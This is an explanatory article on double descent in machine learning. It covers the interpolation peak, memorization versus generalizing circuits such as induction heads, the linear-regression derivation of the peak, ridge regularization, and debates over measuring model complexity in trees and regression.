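# Double descent in neural networks and the competition between memorized data and generalizing circuits

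## What double descent is and what a network can memorize

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. The peak tends to occur where the model is just large enough to fit all of its training data. The same pattern can appear when a single model trains for longer or gets more data.

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model may have a few dozen parameters, and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which is the model's average error on the examples it learns from. The test loss is its average error on new examples from the same source, and is usually the number people care about. A model with enough parameters can overfit, which means it fits accidents in its training data, such as a mislabelled photo, and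 its test loss rises while its training loss keeps falling.

Statisticians traditionally explained overfitting as a trade-off between bias, the error of a model too rigid to express the real pattern, and variance, the error of a model so flexible that a different sample of training data would have produced a quite different fit. Adding parameters reduces bias and increases variance, so the test loss should follow a single U-shaped curve, lowest at an intermediate number of parameters. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

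By then practitioners were ignoring this advice and building neural networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and these networks still did well on new data. Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U is the left-hand part of a longer curve. The curve continues rightward to the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit every training example. Test loss rises to an interpolation peak there, then falls again in the second descent.

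Their clearest curve comes from 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model was a two-layer network whose first layer was random and stayed fixed, so training adjusted only the weights on the second layer's inputs, which are called features. Below 10,000 features, the test loss followed the classical U-shaped curve. At 10,000 features, the model fitted every training image but was useless for classifying new ones. With more features, it improved quickly and ended up better than at the bottom of the U.

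Belkin and colleagues argue that extra parameters can help even after the training error reaches zero because a larger model has more ways to fit the data perfectly. Their procedure picks the fit with the smallest weights, which tends to be the smoothest. When they fitted a curve through ten points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut their measure of the size of the weights from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

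Whether a network counts as large depends on its training data. A classifier with several outputs needs roughly as many parameters as the number of examples times the number of classes to fit everything. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photos in a thousand classes, that is around a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks had fewer than that in 2019, and Belkin and colleagues concluded that the old U-shaped curve still described their test error.

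*Deep Double Descent* (Barak, 2019) summarizes experiments that Boaz Barak and his co-authors ran on more conventional networks, for image classification and machine translation. They found the peak as they added parameters (model-wise double descent) and as they trained a single network for more epochs, or passes through its data (epoch-wise double descent). Oddly, adding training examples can also make test loss worse. More examples push the interpolation threshold towards larger models, so a network that easily fitted a small dataset may only just fit a bigger one. This is sample-wise double descent, which Barak describes as a regime where "more data hurts".

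### Early sightings

Belkin and colleagues named double descent and suggested that earlier researchers had probably overlooked it. They argued that classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, and that when they used richer models they nearly always added regularization (penalties or smoothing that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly), which flattens the peak.

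Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that Vallet and colleagues had already produced the double descent curve in 1989, on artificial data. Vallet and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution, which is the parameter setting with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data exactly. They varied the number of examples n and kept the number of features N fixed. Physicists working on learning at the time often plotted error against n/N, and in 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that error falls as soon as n/N moves away from 1 in either direction. Duin showed similar curves on real data in 2000.

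Some of this older work also found learners with no peak. In Duin's experiments, a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between two classes, kept improving. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went well beyond minimum-norm regression, to neural networks and random forests. So the peak dates from the 1980s, and the new claim in 2019 was that it appears in many kinds of model.

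### Stored answers and general procedures

A network can reach a low training loss in two ways. Suppose its training data contains the sum 37 + 48 = 85. The network could store that as an isolated fact, which wouldn't help it compute 38 + 48. Or it could learn a procedure, such as adding the units, carrying the one, and adding the tens. A complete table of sums for the numbers 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and for 0 to 999 it has a million. The procedure needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers get. Both methods score perfectly on the training data, so distinguishing them requires testing the network on sums it wasn't trained on.

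In the sense that matters for double descent, memorization is information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what it could infer from the general pattern of the data. A network that can add has not memorized that 37 + 48 = 85, because it can compute the answer. But if the training data includes 37 + 48 = 91, a network that answers 91 must have stored it, because no procedure for adding gives that result. Researchers add wrong answers like this on purpose, and they call the share of training examples with wrong answers the label noise.

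A model's capacity is the largest amount of memorized information that a model with that number of parameters can hold after training. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A circuit is a set of weights inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. A generalizing circuit computes a rule that is valid for unseen inputs, as the adding procedure does.

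### The induction head

The best-studied generalizing circuit in language models is the induction head. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and brings in a blend of their information in those proportions. A head attends to a token when it gives that token a high weight.

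Attention enables in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the current input to predict what follows, without any change to its weights. For example, a model can correctly complete a surname that was not in its training data the second time the name appears on a page.

A model reading *Harry Potter* might split the surname into the tokens "Pot" and "ter". When the name first occurs, a head in an early layer attends from "ter" to the token just before it and adds a mark to the vector at "ter" meaning "preceded by Pot". When "Pot" occurs again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares it with the marks at all earlier positions and finds a match at the old "ter". It attends there and copies what it finds, which raises the probability of "ter" as the next token. The induction head cannot work without the marks added by the earlier head.

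The circuit needs two layers because an attention head computes each weight from only the two positions it is comparing, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The position of "ter" contains no information about "Pot" until an earlier head has put it there. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that training moves its weights along only 19 directions. Only three mattered by the end, and they correspond to looking back one step, matching and copying. When the team froze the other 16, the induction head still formed, if anything slightly sooner.

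Nothing in the mechanism depends on which two tokens are involved. It works on pairs that never stood together in the training data, which a stored table of common word pairs could not do. The standard test for induction heads exploits this. Researchers feed the model a string of L random tokens, typically 50, followed by an exact copy of the string, and record the weight a(i → j) that a head gives to position j when it processes position i. As Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it, the head's prefix-matching score is

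PS = (1/L) · Σ a(i → i − L + 1), with i running from L + 1 to 2L.

Position i − L holds the earlier copy of the current token, so position i − L + 1 holds the token that followed it. A score near 1 means that the head nearly always attends to that second position. Because the string is random, the head cannot rely on familiar word pairs to do this. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head only if its output also raises the probability of the token it attends to.

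### What the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, across a wide range of model sizes. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads, did not show the jump.

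After the jump, models got much better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position could also draw on the token before it. A single layer could then do what induction heads do, and one-layer models made the jump as well. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing individual heads from trained models and measuring the effect. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, where the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning is correlational.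 They also raise the possibility that the jump may occur when a network can first combine its layers, and that induction heads are only one of several results.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using a different measure. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new case to solve, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. The heads that mattered most were function-vector heads, whose output is a compact code for the task. Many heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction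 heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found evidence on the other side when they removed a small share of the induction heads from two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to guessing, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt reply that such ablations also remove heads that do both jobs. That plausibly explains the language results, but it is less convincing for abstract patterns, where the task may be mostly matching and copying. Yin and Steinhardt also ran their own tests on natural-language tasks, not abstract patterns.

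In the Pythia models, a family with public snapshots from throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt guess that the simpler induction circuit is a stepping stone to the function-vector circuit, but nobody had yet tested this by suppressing induction heads during training. If they are right, anything that harms induction heads early in training could impair more than copying.

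### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turns out to be no constant of nature. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with many different settings and found that two numbers predict when the heads appear: the batch size B (how many passages the model sees per update of its weights) and the context size C (how many tokens each passage holds). The number of updates needed is about

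U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives roughly 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed points correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

By this formula, induction heads form in fewer updates when passages are longer. Muşat and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for their minimal model, in which the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. The difference between the tasks seems to explain this. Longer passages of natural text contain more repeated word pairs, and each update covers more tokens, while a longer input in an artificial lookup task mostly adds distractors. Aoyama and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar conflict with another study.

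Whether the heads form depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how frequently a token recurs within a passage and how reliably the same token follows it again. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When a tenth of the tokens were recurrences, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, no heads formed, however common the recurrences were.

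These repeats occur within a single passage, where copying from a few lines back lowers the loss. When a document repeats many times during training, the model can also lower its loss by storing the document. The stored text and the copying circuit must fit in the same finite set of weights. Does storing examples take parameters away from the circuits that generalize?

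## Why the error peaks in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much memorizing the training data worsens predictions. A linear model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each feature (floor area, age) by a weight and adding the results. If the prices in the training data contain random errors and the model fits them perfectly, those errors must have changed its weights. The same weights also encode the general pattern, so predictions for new houses become less accurate. How much less accurate depends mainly on how close the number of weights is to the number of training examples.

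### The set-up

Suppose there are n training examples with p features each, and that each target is

y = x · β + ε,

where x is the list of features, β is the list of true weights, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². In the simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning that they are independent of one another and all vary by the same amount (variance 1). The signal strength r² is the sum of the squares of the true weights. With r² = 5 and s² = 1, five sixths of the variation in the targets is real pattern and one sixth is noise.

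The excess risk is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for a new example and the noise-free target x · β. The test loss is the excess risk plus s², since no model can predict the noise. For isotropic features, the excess risk is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights.

With fewer features than examples, one setting of the weights gives the lowest training loss. Once there are more features than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and theorists usually study the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, the standard training method, also reaches this solution if the weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. In linear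 regression, this means adding a multiple of each training example to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore never gain a component at right angles to all the examples, and the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit without such a component.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Take two features whose true weights are both 1, and two training examples. The first example has features (1, 0) and target 1. The second has features (1, 0.1), so its target should be 1.1, but noise has made it 1.2. The first example forces the first weight to be 1. The second then forces the second weight to be (1.2 − 1)/0.1 = 2. An error of 0.1 in a target has become an error of 1 in a weight, so the model predicts 2 instead of 1 for a new example with features (0, 1).

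The fit had to work out the second weight from two examples that barely differ in the second feature. The singular value decomposition extends this to any dataset. Write the features as a table X with n rows and p columns. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of features, and gives each one a singular value dᵢ that measures how widely the training examples spread along it. (The square of dᵢ is the sum of the squares of the examples' coordinates in that direction.) It also gives each direction a pattern uᵢ, a list of n numbers with length 1, proportional to those coordinates. Least squares then gives

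fitted weight along vᵢ = true weight along vᵢ + (uᵢ · ε)/dᵢ.

The quantity uᵢ · ε is the part of the noise that happens to line up with the pattern, and its variance is s² in every direction. So the same amount of noise enters everywhere, and the fit divides it by dᵢ. Adding up the squared errors gives

excess risk from noise = s² · Σ 1/dᵢ²,

where the sum runs over the directions with a nonzero singular value. When p is larger than n, there are also p − n directions along which the training examples do not extend at all. The minimum-norm solution puts zero weight there, which keeps out the noise and loses the signal.

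### Why the smallest singular values approach zero

Suppose there are 100 examples and p features. Each feature is a column of 100 numbers with a squared length of about 100. A combination of the other columns can reproduce part of that column, and only the leftover part helps determine that feature's weight. The other p − 1 columns span p − 1 of the 100 dimensions, so the leftover part has an average squared length of 100 − (p − 1). That is 51 with 50 features, 11 with 90 and 1 with 100.

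The smallest singular value can't be larger than the length of the shortest leftover. At 100 features, the smallest singular value is typically around 0.1, while the root-mean-square singular value is 10. For large random tables, the smallest nonzero singular value is about |√n − √p|, which is zero when p equals n.

Beyond the threshold, the examples and the features swap roles. Each example is a list of p numbers, and the part of it that no weighted sum of the other examples can reproduce has an average squared length of p − n + 1. With 200 features and 100 examples, that is 101, compared with about 200 for the whole example. The examples are again distinct enough that fitting each one's noise takes only small changes to the weights.

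The same leftovers determine the size of the peak, because Σ 1/dᵢ² equals the sum of 1/(squared length) over all the leftovers. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average of 1/(squared length) below the threshold is 1/(n − p − 1). Each of the p columns has one leftover, so noise adds s² · p/(n − p − 1) to the risk. Above the threshold there are n leftovers, and noise adds s² · n/(p − n − 1).

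### The curve in numbers

Hastie and colleagues proved the large-scale version for a much wider class of features. When n and p grow together and their ratio g = p/n stays fixed, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution approaches

s² · g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

r² · (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

The terms with s² are the variance derived above, and the term with r² is bias. The bias arises because the training examples cover only n of the p directions, so on average they capture a fraction n/p of the signal, and the minimum-norm solution misses the rest.

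With s² = 1 and r² = 5, the excess risk is 1 at g = 0.5, 9 at g = 0.9, and infinite at the threshold. At g = 1.1 it is about 10.5, of which noise accounts for 10. It falls to 3.5 at g = 2, then rises to 4.25 at g = 5 as the bias comes to dominate. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of 5, so fitting the data is worse than ignoring it between g = 0.83 and g = 1.25.

Past the threshold, the variance falls because a model with more features can spread the same fit across more weights. Hastie and colleagues' formula for the squared size of the fitted weights gives about 14.5 at g = 1.1, 3.5 at g = 2 and 1.25 at g = 5. Belkin and colleagues saw similar shrinkage when they fitted a curve through ten points.

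However, this curve doesn't show that large models are better. Past the threshold, the risk falls only to about 3.5, near g = 1.8, while at the far left of the curve it is close to zero. There isn't really a first descent either, since the risk rises all the way from g = 0 to the threshold. This happens because the calculation holds the signal strength fixed and the model already has every feature that matters. Moving right spreads the same signal over more features, which adds weights to estimate but no new information.

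### When the second valley is lower

In practice, people add features because the existing ones don't capture everything that determines the target. Hastie and colleagues represent this with a misspecified model, which lacks some of the relevant features. The model can't predict the part of the signal that depends on the missing features, and that part acts as additional noise during training.

Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g)², one of the cases that Hastie and colleagues plot. A quarter of the signal is then missing at g = 1 and a ninth at g = 2. With the same s² and r² as before, the excess risk starts at 5 with no features and falls to a first valley of about 4.6 near g = 0.2. It climbs to nearly 23 by g = 0.9 and later drops to a second valley of about 4.1 near g = 3. This is the full double descent curve, with the lower valley on the right. As g grows further, the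 risk eventually rises back towards 5.

Hastie and colleagues also found a case in which the risk falls steadily past the threshold, and the best model is the one with the most features. In this case, a few hidden factors determine the target, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Adding features therefore averages out the noise. The researchers consider this case closer to the behaviour of neural networks, and it seems to describe images fairly well, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

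### Three conditions for a peak

Small singular values are the usual explanation of the peak, but they are not sufficient. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, identify three factors that must be present together. They can be read off the error that noise causes in the prediction for a new example x, which is

Σ (1/dᵢ) · (x · vᵢ) · (uᵢ · E).

The list E holds the residuals, which are the errors that even the best possible linear model would make on the training targets. A direction causes a large error only when its singular value is small, the new example extends along it, and the residuals line up with its pattern. These three factors, the first of which is one over the singular value, are multiplied together, so the direction adds almost no error if any of them is close to zero.

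The two-example fit above shows why the second factor matters. A new example with features (1, 0) gets exactly the right prediction because it has no component along the badly estimated direction. Similarly, if nearly every house in a country has one kitchen, the number of kitchens will have a small singular value and a badly estimated weight. This does little harm, since nearly all new houses will have one kitchen too. The error peaks only if the training examples happen to vary little in some directions where new examples vary as usual. When p is close to n, random sampling produces such directions even if every feature varies equally in the population.

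As for the third factor, setting s² = 0 in Hastie and colleagues' first pair of formulas removes the peak. The excess risk is zero up to the threshold and then climbs smoothly, reaching 2.5 at g = 2. But *Double Descent Demystified*, a web version of the paper by Schaeffer and his co-authors on ICLR Blogposts, notes that residuals can also be regular patterns that a linear model can't express, rather than random noise. In the misspecified model, for example, the missing features leave residuals even without noise, and the excess risk still reaches about 14 at g = 0.9.

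Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on real datasets. Ordinary linear regression produced double descent, and removing any one of the three factors made it disappear. Schaeffer remarks in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* (2023), a summary of the later workshop version, that earlier work had emphasized the singular values and that these alone are not enough.

### How ridge regularization suppresses the peak

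Ridge regularization adds a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The fit then multiplies the noise in each direction by dᵢ/(dᵢ² + λ) instead of 1/dᵢ. It also keeps only a fraction dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ) of the signal in that direction.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2020) shows that the best penalty for isotropic features is λ = p · s²/r². With 100 examples, 100 features and the noise and signal used above, the best penalty is 20. In a direction with singular value 0.1, this penalty reduces the multiplier on the noise from 10 to 0.005. The fit also loses practically all the signal in that direction, but an average direction holds only a hundredth of the signal. A direction with singular value 10 keeps 83% of its signal. The penalty therefore suppresses the fit in directions that the data hardly determines and leaves the others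 mostly unchanged.

With the best penalty, the excess risk is the average of

Σ s²/(dᵢ² + p · s²/r²),

where the sum now includes the directions with a singular value of zero. Adding a training example can never reduce a singular value, so no term in the sum can grow. This is the core of Nakkiran and colleagues' proof that, with the best penalty, more data never hurts on average.

Without a regularization penalty, more training data can greatly increase the error. In one example with 500 features, r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, Hastie and colleagues' formulas give an excess risk of 0.75 with 250 training examples and about 2.35 with 450. This is sample-wise double descent, and here it occurs because the number of training examples, n, approaches the number of features, p.

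The table below uses Hastie and colleagues' formulas with s² = 1 and r² = 5. "All signal" means the model has every relevant feature. "Growing signal" is the misspecified case in which the missing share is 1/(1 + g)².

| g = p/n | All signal, no penalty | All signal, best ridge | Growing signal, no penalty | Growing signal, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 5.44 | 3.46 |
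| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 | 22.82 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 4.24 |

In the last column, the best model is near g = 1, where unpenalized models do worst. It beats every unpenalized model in the growing-signal case, including those in the second valley. A practitioner who tuned the penalty would therefore see no peak and have no reason to go far past the threshold. Tuning doesn't require knowing s² and r². Hastie and colleagues proved that, for isotropic features, choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation (testing the model on each example after fitting it to the others) works as well in the limit as knowing the best value.

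Nakkiran and colleagues proved a similar result for model size. They showed that when models are fitted to a random projection of the features with the best penalty, larger models are never worse. These guarantees depend on the isotropic set-up. The team also constructed a counterexample in which more data hurts even at the best λ, using non-Gaussian data and noise whose size varies between examples. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they conjecture that more data still never hurts, and their numerical checks support this. In experiments with image-classifying neural networks, a well-tuned penalty also reduced or removed the peak.

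In Hastie and colleagues' model with hidden factors, the best ridge penalty λ approaches zero when the features far outnumber the examples, even if the targets are noisy. The measurement noise in the features already acts much like a ridge penalty, so adding another doesn't help.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a penalty. Each step closes a fraction of the remaining gap in each direction, and this fraction is proportional to dᵢ². With 100 examples and 100 features, the largest singular value is about 20, which limits the step size to roughly 1/400. Each step then closes a quarter of the gap in a direction with singular value 10, but only a forty-thousandth in one with singular value 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the first gap has closed almost completely, while the second has closed by only about 2.5%, so the multiplier on the noise in the second direction is about 0.25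 instead of 10. In this example, the peak would take tens of thousands of steps to appear fully.

### Several peaks from mixed data

So far, all the training examples have come from the same source. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes what happens when the training data mixes sources with different statistics. The model is a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, whose first layer is random and fixed, so training is still linear regression on m random combinations of the inputs. In the simplest case, two groups of examples have the same true weights and no label noise, but the inputs in the second group are much smaller.

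The test loss then has two peaks, the usual one where m equals the total number of examples and an extra one where m equals the number of examples in the first group. The second group's small inputs contribute very little to the training loss, so at the extra peak the model behaves as though it were only just able to fit the first group alone. The second group still limits the error slightly, which keeps the extra peak finite. The height of this peak is inversely proportional to the scale of the second group's inputs relative to the first's, so it is ten times higher when those inputs are a hundred times smaller than when they are ten times smaller.

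More groups can give more peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob mixed four groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, in decreasing order of scale, and found peaks near m = 50, 150, 350 and 600, the running totals of the group sizes. The groups do not have to differ in scale to produce separate peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also mixed two groups, with 1,000 examples in total, that differed in how evenly the variation was spread across directions. When the group with the more even spread had 250, 500 or 750 examples, the first peak moved to match, and the second stayed at 1,000.

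Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob stress that triple descent can occur without label noise or nonlinear networks, although earlier work had linked it to both. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' third condition. When the inputs have more dimensions than the model has random combinations, the model cannot express the true rule exactly, and the part it misses serves as the residual.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found the extra peaks when the inputs were real images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos). They created the second group artificially, by rescaling or transforming images, and generated the targets with a random linear rule instead of using the images' real labels. They also used almost no regularization, a setting in which peaks are easiest to see. The experiments confirm the mathematics on realistic inputs, but they don't show that ordinary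 mixed datasets produce several peaks. Repeating some examples also makes a dataset uneven, and regression with duplicated examples comes up again with language models trained on repeated text.

### What carries over to deep networks

Linear regression is most directly linked to neural networks through a regime called lazy training, in which some very large networks fit their data while their weights barely move from their random starting values. The network's output is then close to a linear function of the change in its weights. Each weight contributes one feature, whose value for a given input is the sensitivity of the output to that weight. Training such a network is approximately linear regression with far more features than examples, and gradient descent approximately finds the minimum-norm solution.

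These features are complicated functions of the input, not independent random numbers, so it isn't obvious that the same formulas apply. Hastie and colleagues checked one case, passing random inputs through a random layer with a particular kind of nonlinearity, and the risk converged to the same formulas as for isotropic features. They expect this to hold more widely, but they say the main limitation is that their features are fixed in advance. Most useful networks learn their features during training. Linear regression has nothing that corresponds to the formation of a learned circuit such as an induction head.

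The broad shape of the curve does not seem to depend on that difference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a linear model and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. It also reports that larger networks in the second descent reach a similar training loss but can be more compressible, which resembles the shrinking weights in regression. The residual plays a similar role in deep networks too. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) found that noise in the training data strongly influences whether deep networks show a peak, and they argue that large networks fit the noisy examples while keeping them separate from the clean ones around them. Linear regression has a simple version of this, in which the weights that fit the noise are spread over so many directions that they have little effect on any new example.

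The results on regularization may explain why many people who train networks have never seen a peak. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* notes that the peak can be weak or missing even without weight decay (the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty) or early stopping, and proposes that the behavior of the training procedure explains this. In a linear model, slow progress along directions with small singular values would weaken or remove the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common training practices, including early stopping, may be why double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers plot language models' loss against their size. A more basic reason is that a language model that reads most of its training text only once is usually far from fitting it exactly, so it never gets close to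 the threshold.

Of the results for linear regression, the position of the peak transfers least well to deep networks. In regression, the peak occurs where the number of weights p equals the number of training examples n, because each weight can fit one target. In a deep network, the position also depends on the number of outputs, the architecture and the length of training, and researchers disagree about whether the number of parameters is the right measure of a model's complexity.

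## Decision trees, boosting and how complexity is counted

Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in decision trees and boosting as well as in neural networks. Others have objected to the horizontal axis of the plots from those experiments, which uses the number of parameters as a stand-in for complexity. The same objection applies to linear regression.

A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a house is larger than 100 square metres, until the input reaches one of the tree's endpoints, called leaves. The prediction is the average target of the training examples in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, which differ because each split can use only a random subset of the features. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

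### One curve from two settings

Belkin and colleagues trained decision trees on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they raised the number of leaves in a single tree, test loss fell and then rose. A tree with one leaf per training example already fits all the training data and can't use more leaves, so they then added parameters by averaging more and more fully grown trees, and test loss fell again.

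Their boosting experiment had the same two stages. They added trees of at most ten leaves until the training loss was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models. They multiplied each new tree's correction by 0.85 to reach that point quickly. With a multiplier of 0.1, which acts as regularization, the double descent was less apparent.

Belkin and colleagues call this way of measuring capacity "hybrid". Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the hybrid axis produces the second descent. They reran the experiments, varying the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves gave either the classical U or a curve that falls and levels off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees lowered the test loss and never raised it. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves,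 and the second descent began exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Switching at a smaller number of leaves moved the peak or removed it. Some of the resulting curves had a second descent even though the models never fit their training data perfectly.

For forests this is hard to dispute. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, had already noticed that the peak depends on plotting the total number of leaves. According to results in learning theory, the average number of leaves per tree is a better measure of a forest's complexity. A hundred trees with 1,000 leaves each have 100,000 leaves in total but an average of 1,000. Adding more trees of the same size raises the total but not the average, so the second descent occurs at a single point when the average is plotted.

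### The same objection to linear regression

Linear regression is a harder case for the objection, because the experimenter changes only the number of features, p. Curth and colleagues find the second setting inside the minimum-norm solution. They prove that when p exceeds the number of examples n, this solution is identical to the result of a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the inputs to find the n perpendicular directions along which the training examples vary. The second fits ordinary least squares to those n directions. So adding features beyond the n-th changes which directions the model uses, but it still fits only n of them.

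This gives two settings to vary, the number of fitted directions and the number of excess features. Curth and colleagues varied each on Belkin and colleagues' digit data. Fitting more directions produced a U-shaped test loss curve. Adding excess features with the number of directions fixed only lowered the test loss, and their measurements confirmed that it enlarges the smallest singular values. They could also produce several peaks, including some beyond p = n, by alternating between the two settings.

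The argument is weaker here than for forests. A model that fits fewer than n directions leaves out those with the smallest singular values, which is a form of regularization (Curth and colleagues note its similarity to the ridge penalty). Removing the peak this way therefore repeats the familiar result that regularization removes it. The peak also appears without any change of fitting method, since the same rule can be used at every value of p, which is to choose the weights with the smallest norm among those with the lowest training loss. Curth and colleagues have explained why the loss falls after the peak, but a user who follows this rule and adds features one at a time will still meet the peak at p = n.

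### The effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues then propose a different horizontal axis. All the methods above make a prediction for an input x by combining the training labels:

prediction = w₁(x) · y₁ + … + wₙ(x) · yₙ.

Statisticians call such a method a smoother. If the weights are spread over many labels, no single label matters much, and noise in the labels tends to cancel. If one label has all the weight, the prediction inherits all of that label's noise. The effective number of parameters measures where a model lies between these extremes:

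effective number = n · average of (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

where the average runs over a chosen set of inputs.

Suppose a method predicts the mean label of the k nearest of n training examples. Each of those k labels has weight 1/k, so the squared weights sum to 1/k and the effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 examples, that number is 10,000 when k = 1 and 1 when the method averages every label. A tree with one training example in each leaf also has 10,000 effective parameters. A forest of ten such trees has ten times as many leaves, but if the trees pick out ten different examples for a given input, averaging them gives each example's label a weight of 0.1 and the effective number falls to 1,000.

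The effective number of parameters depends on whether it is computed at training or test inputs. At the training inputs, ordinary linear regression with p below n has an effective number of exactly p, which is why statisticians adopted the definition. Once the model fits every label, its prediction at each training input is that input's own label, and the number stays at n however many features are added. At test inputs, the number can still change. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan et al., 2021) had earlier proposed a related count for new inputs, limited to linear regression.

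In the growing-signal case, each added feature captures more of the target. With n = 100 examples, p isotropic features and no penalty, the formulas from the previous section give an effective number of parameters at test inputs of about 100 · g/(1 − g) below the threshold and 100/(g − 1) above it, where g = p/n.

| Features | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, test inputs | Excess risk |
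|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 4.59 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 5.44 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 22.85 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 22.82 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 4.33 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 4.09 |
| 500 | 100 | 25 | 4.31 |

The excess risk has its usual peak near p = 100 when plotted against the number of features, p. When it is plotted against the effective number of parameters at test inputs, the curve moves right as p approaches 100 and then folds back, so models with 50 and 200 features sit at the same place on the axis. This gives two U-shaped curves, one for each side of the threshold, which meet at the former peak, the high right-hand end of both. Luan and colleagues describe the same folding with their own count, and Curth and colleagues found it in their experiments with trees, boosting and regression.

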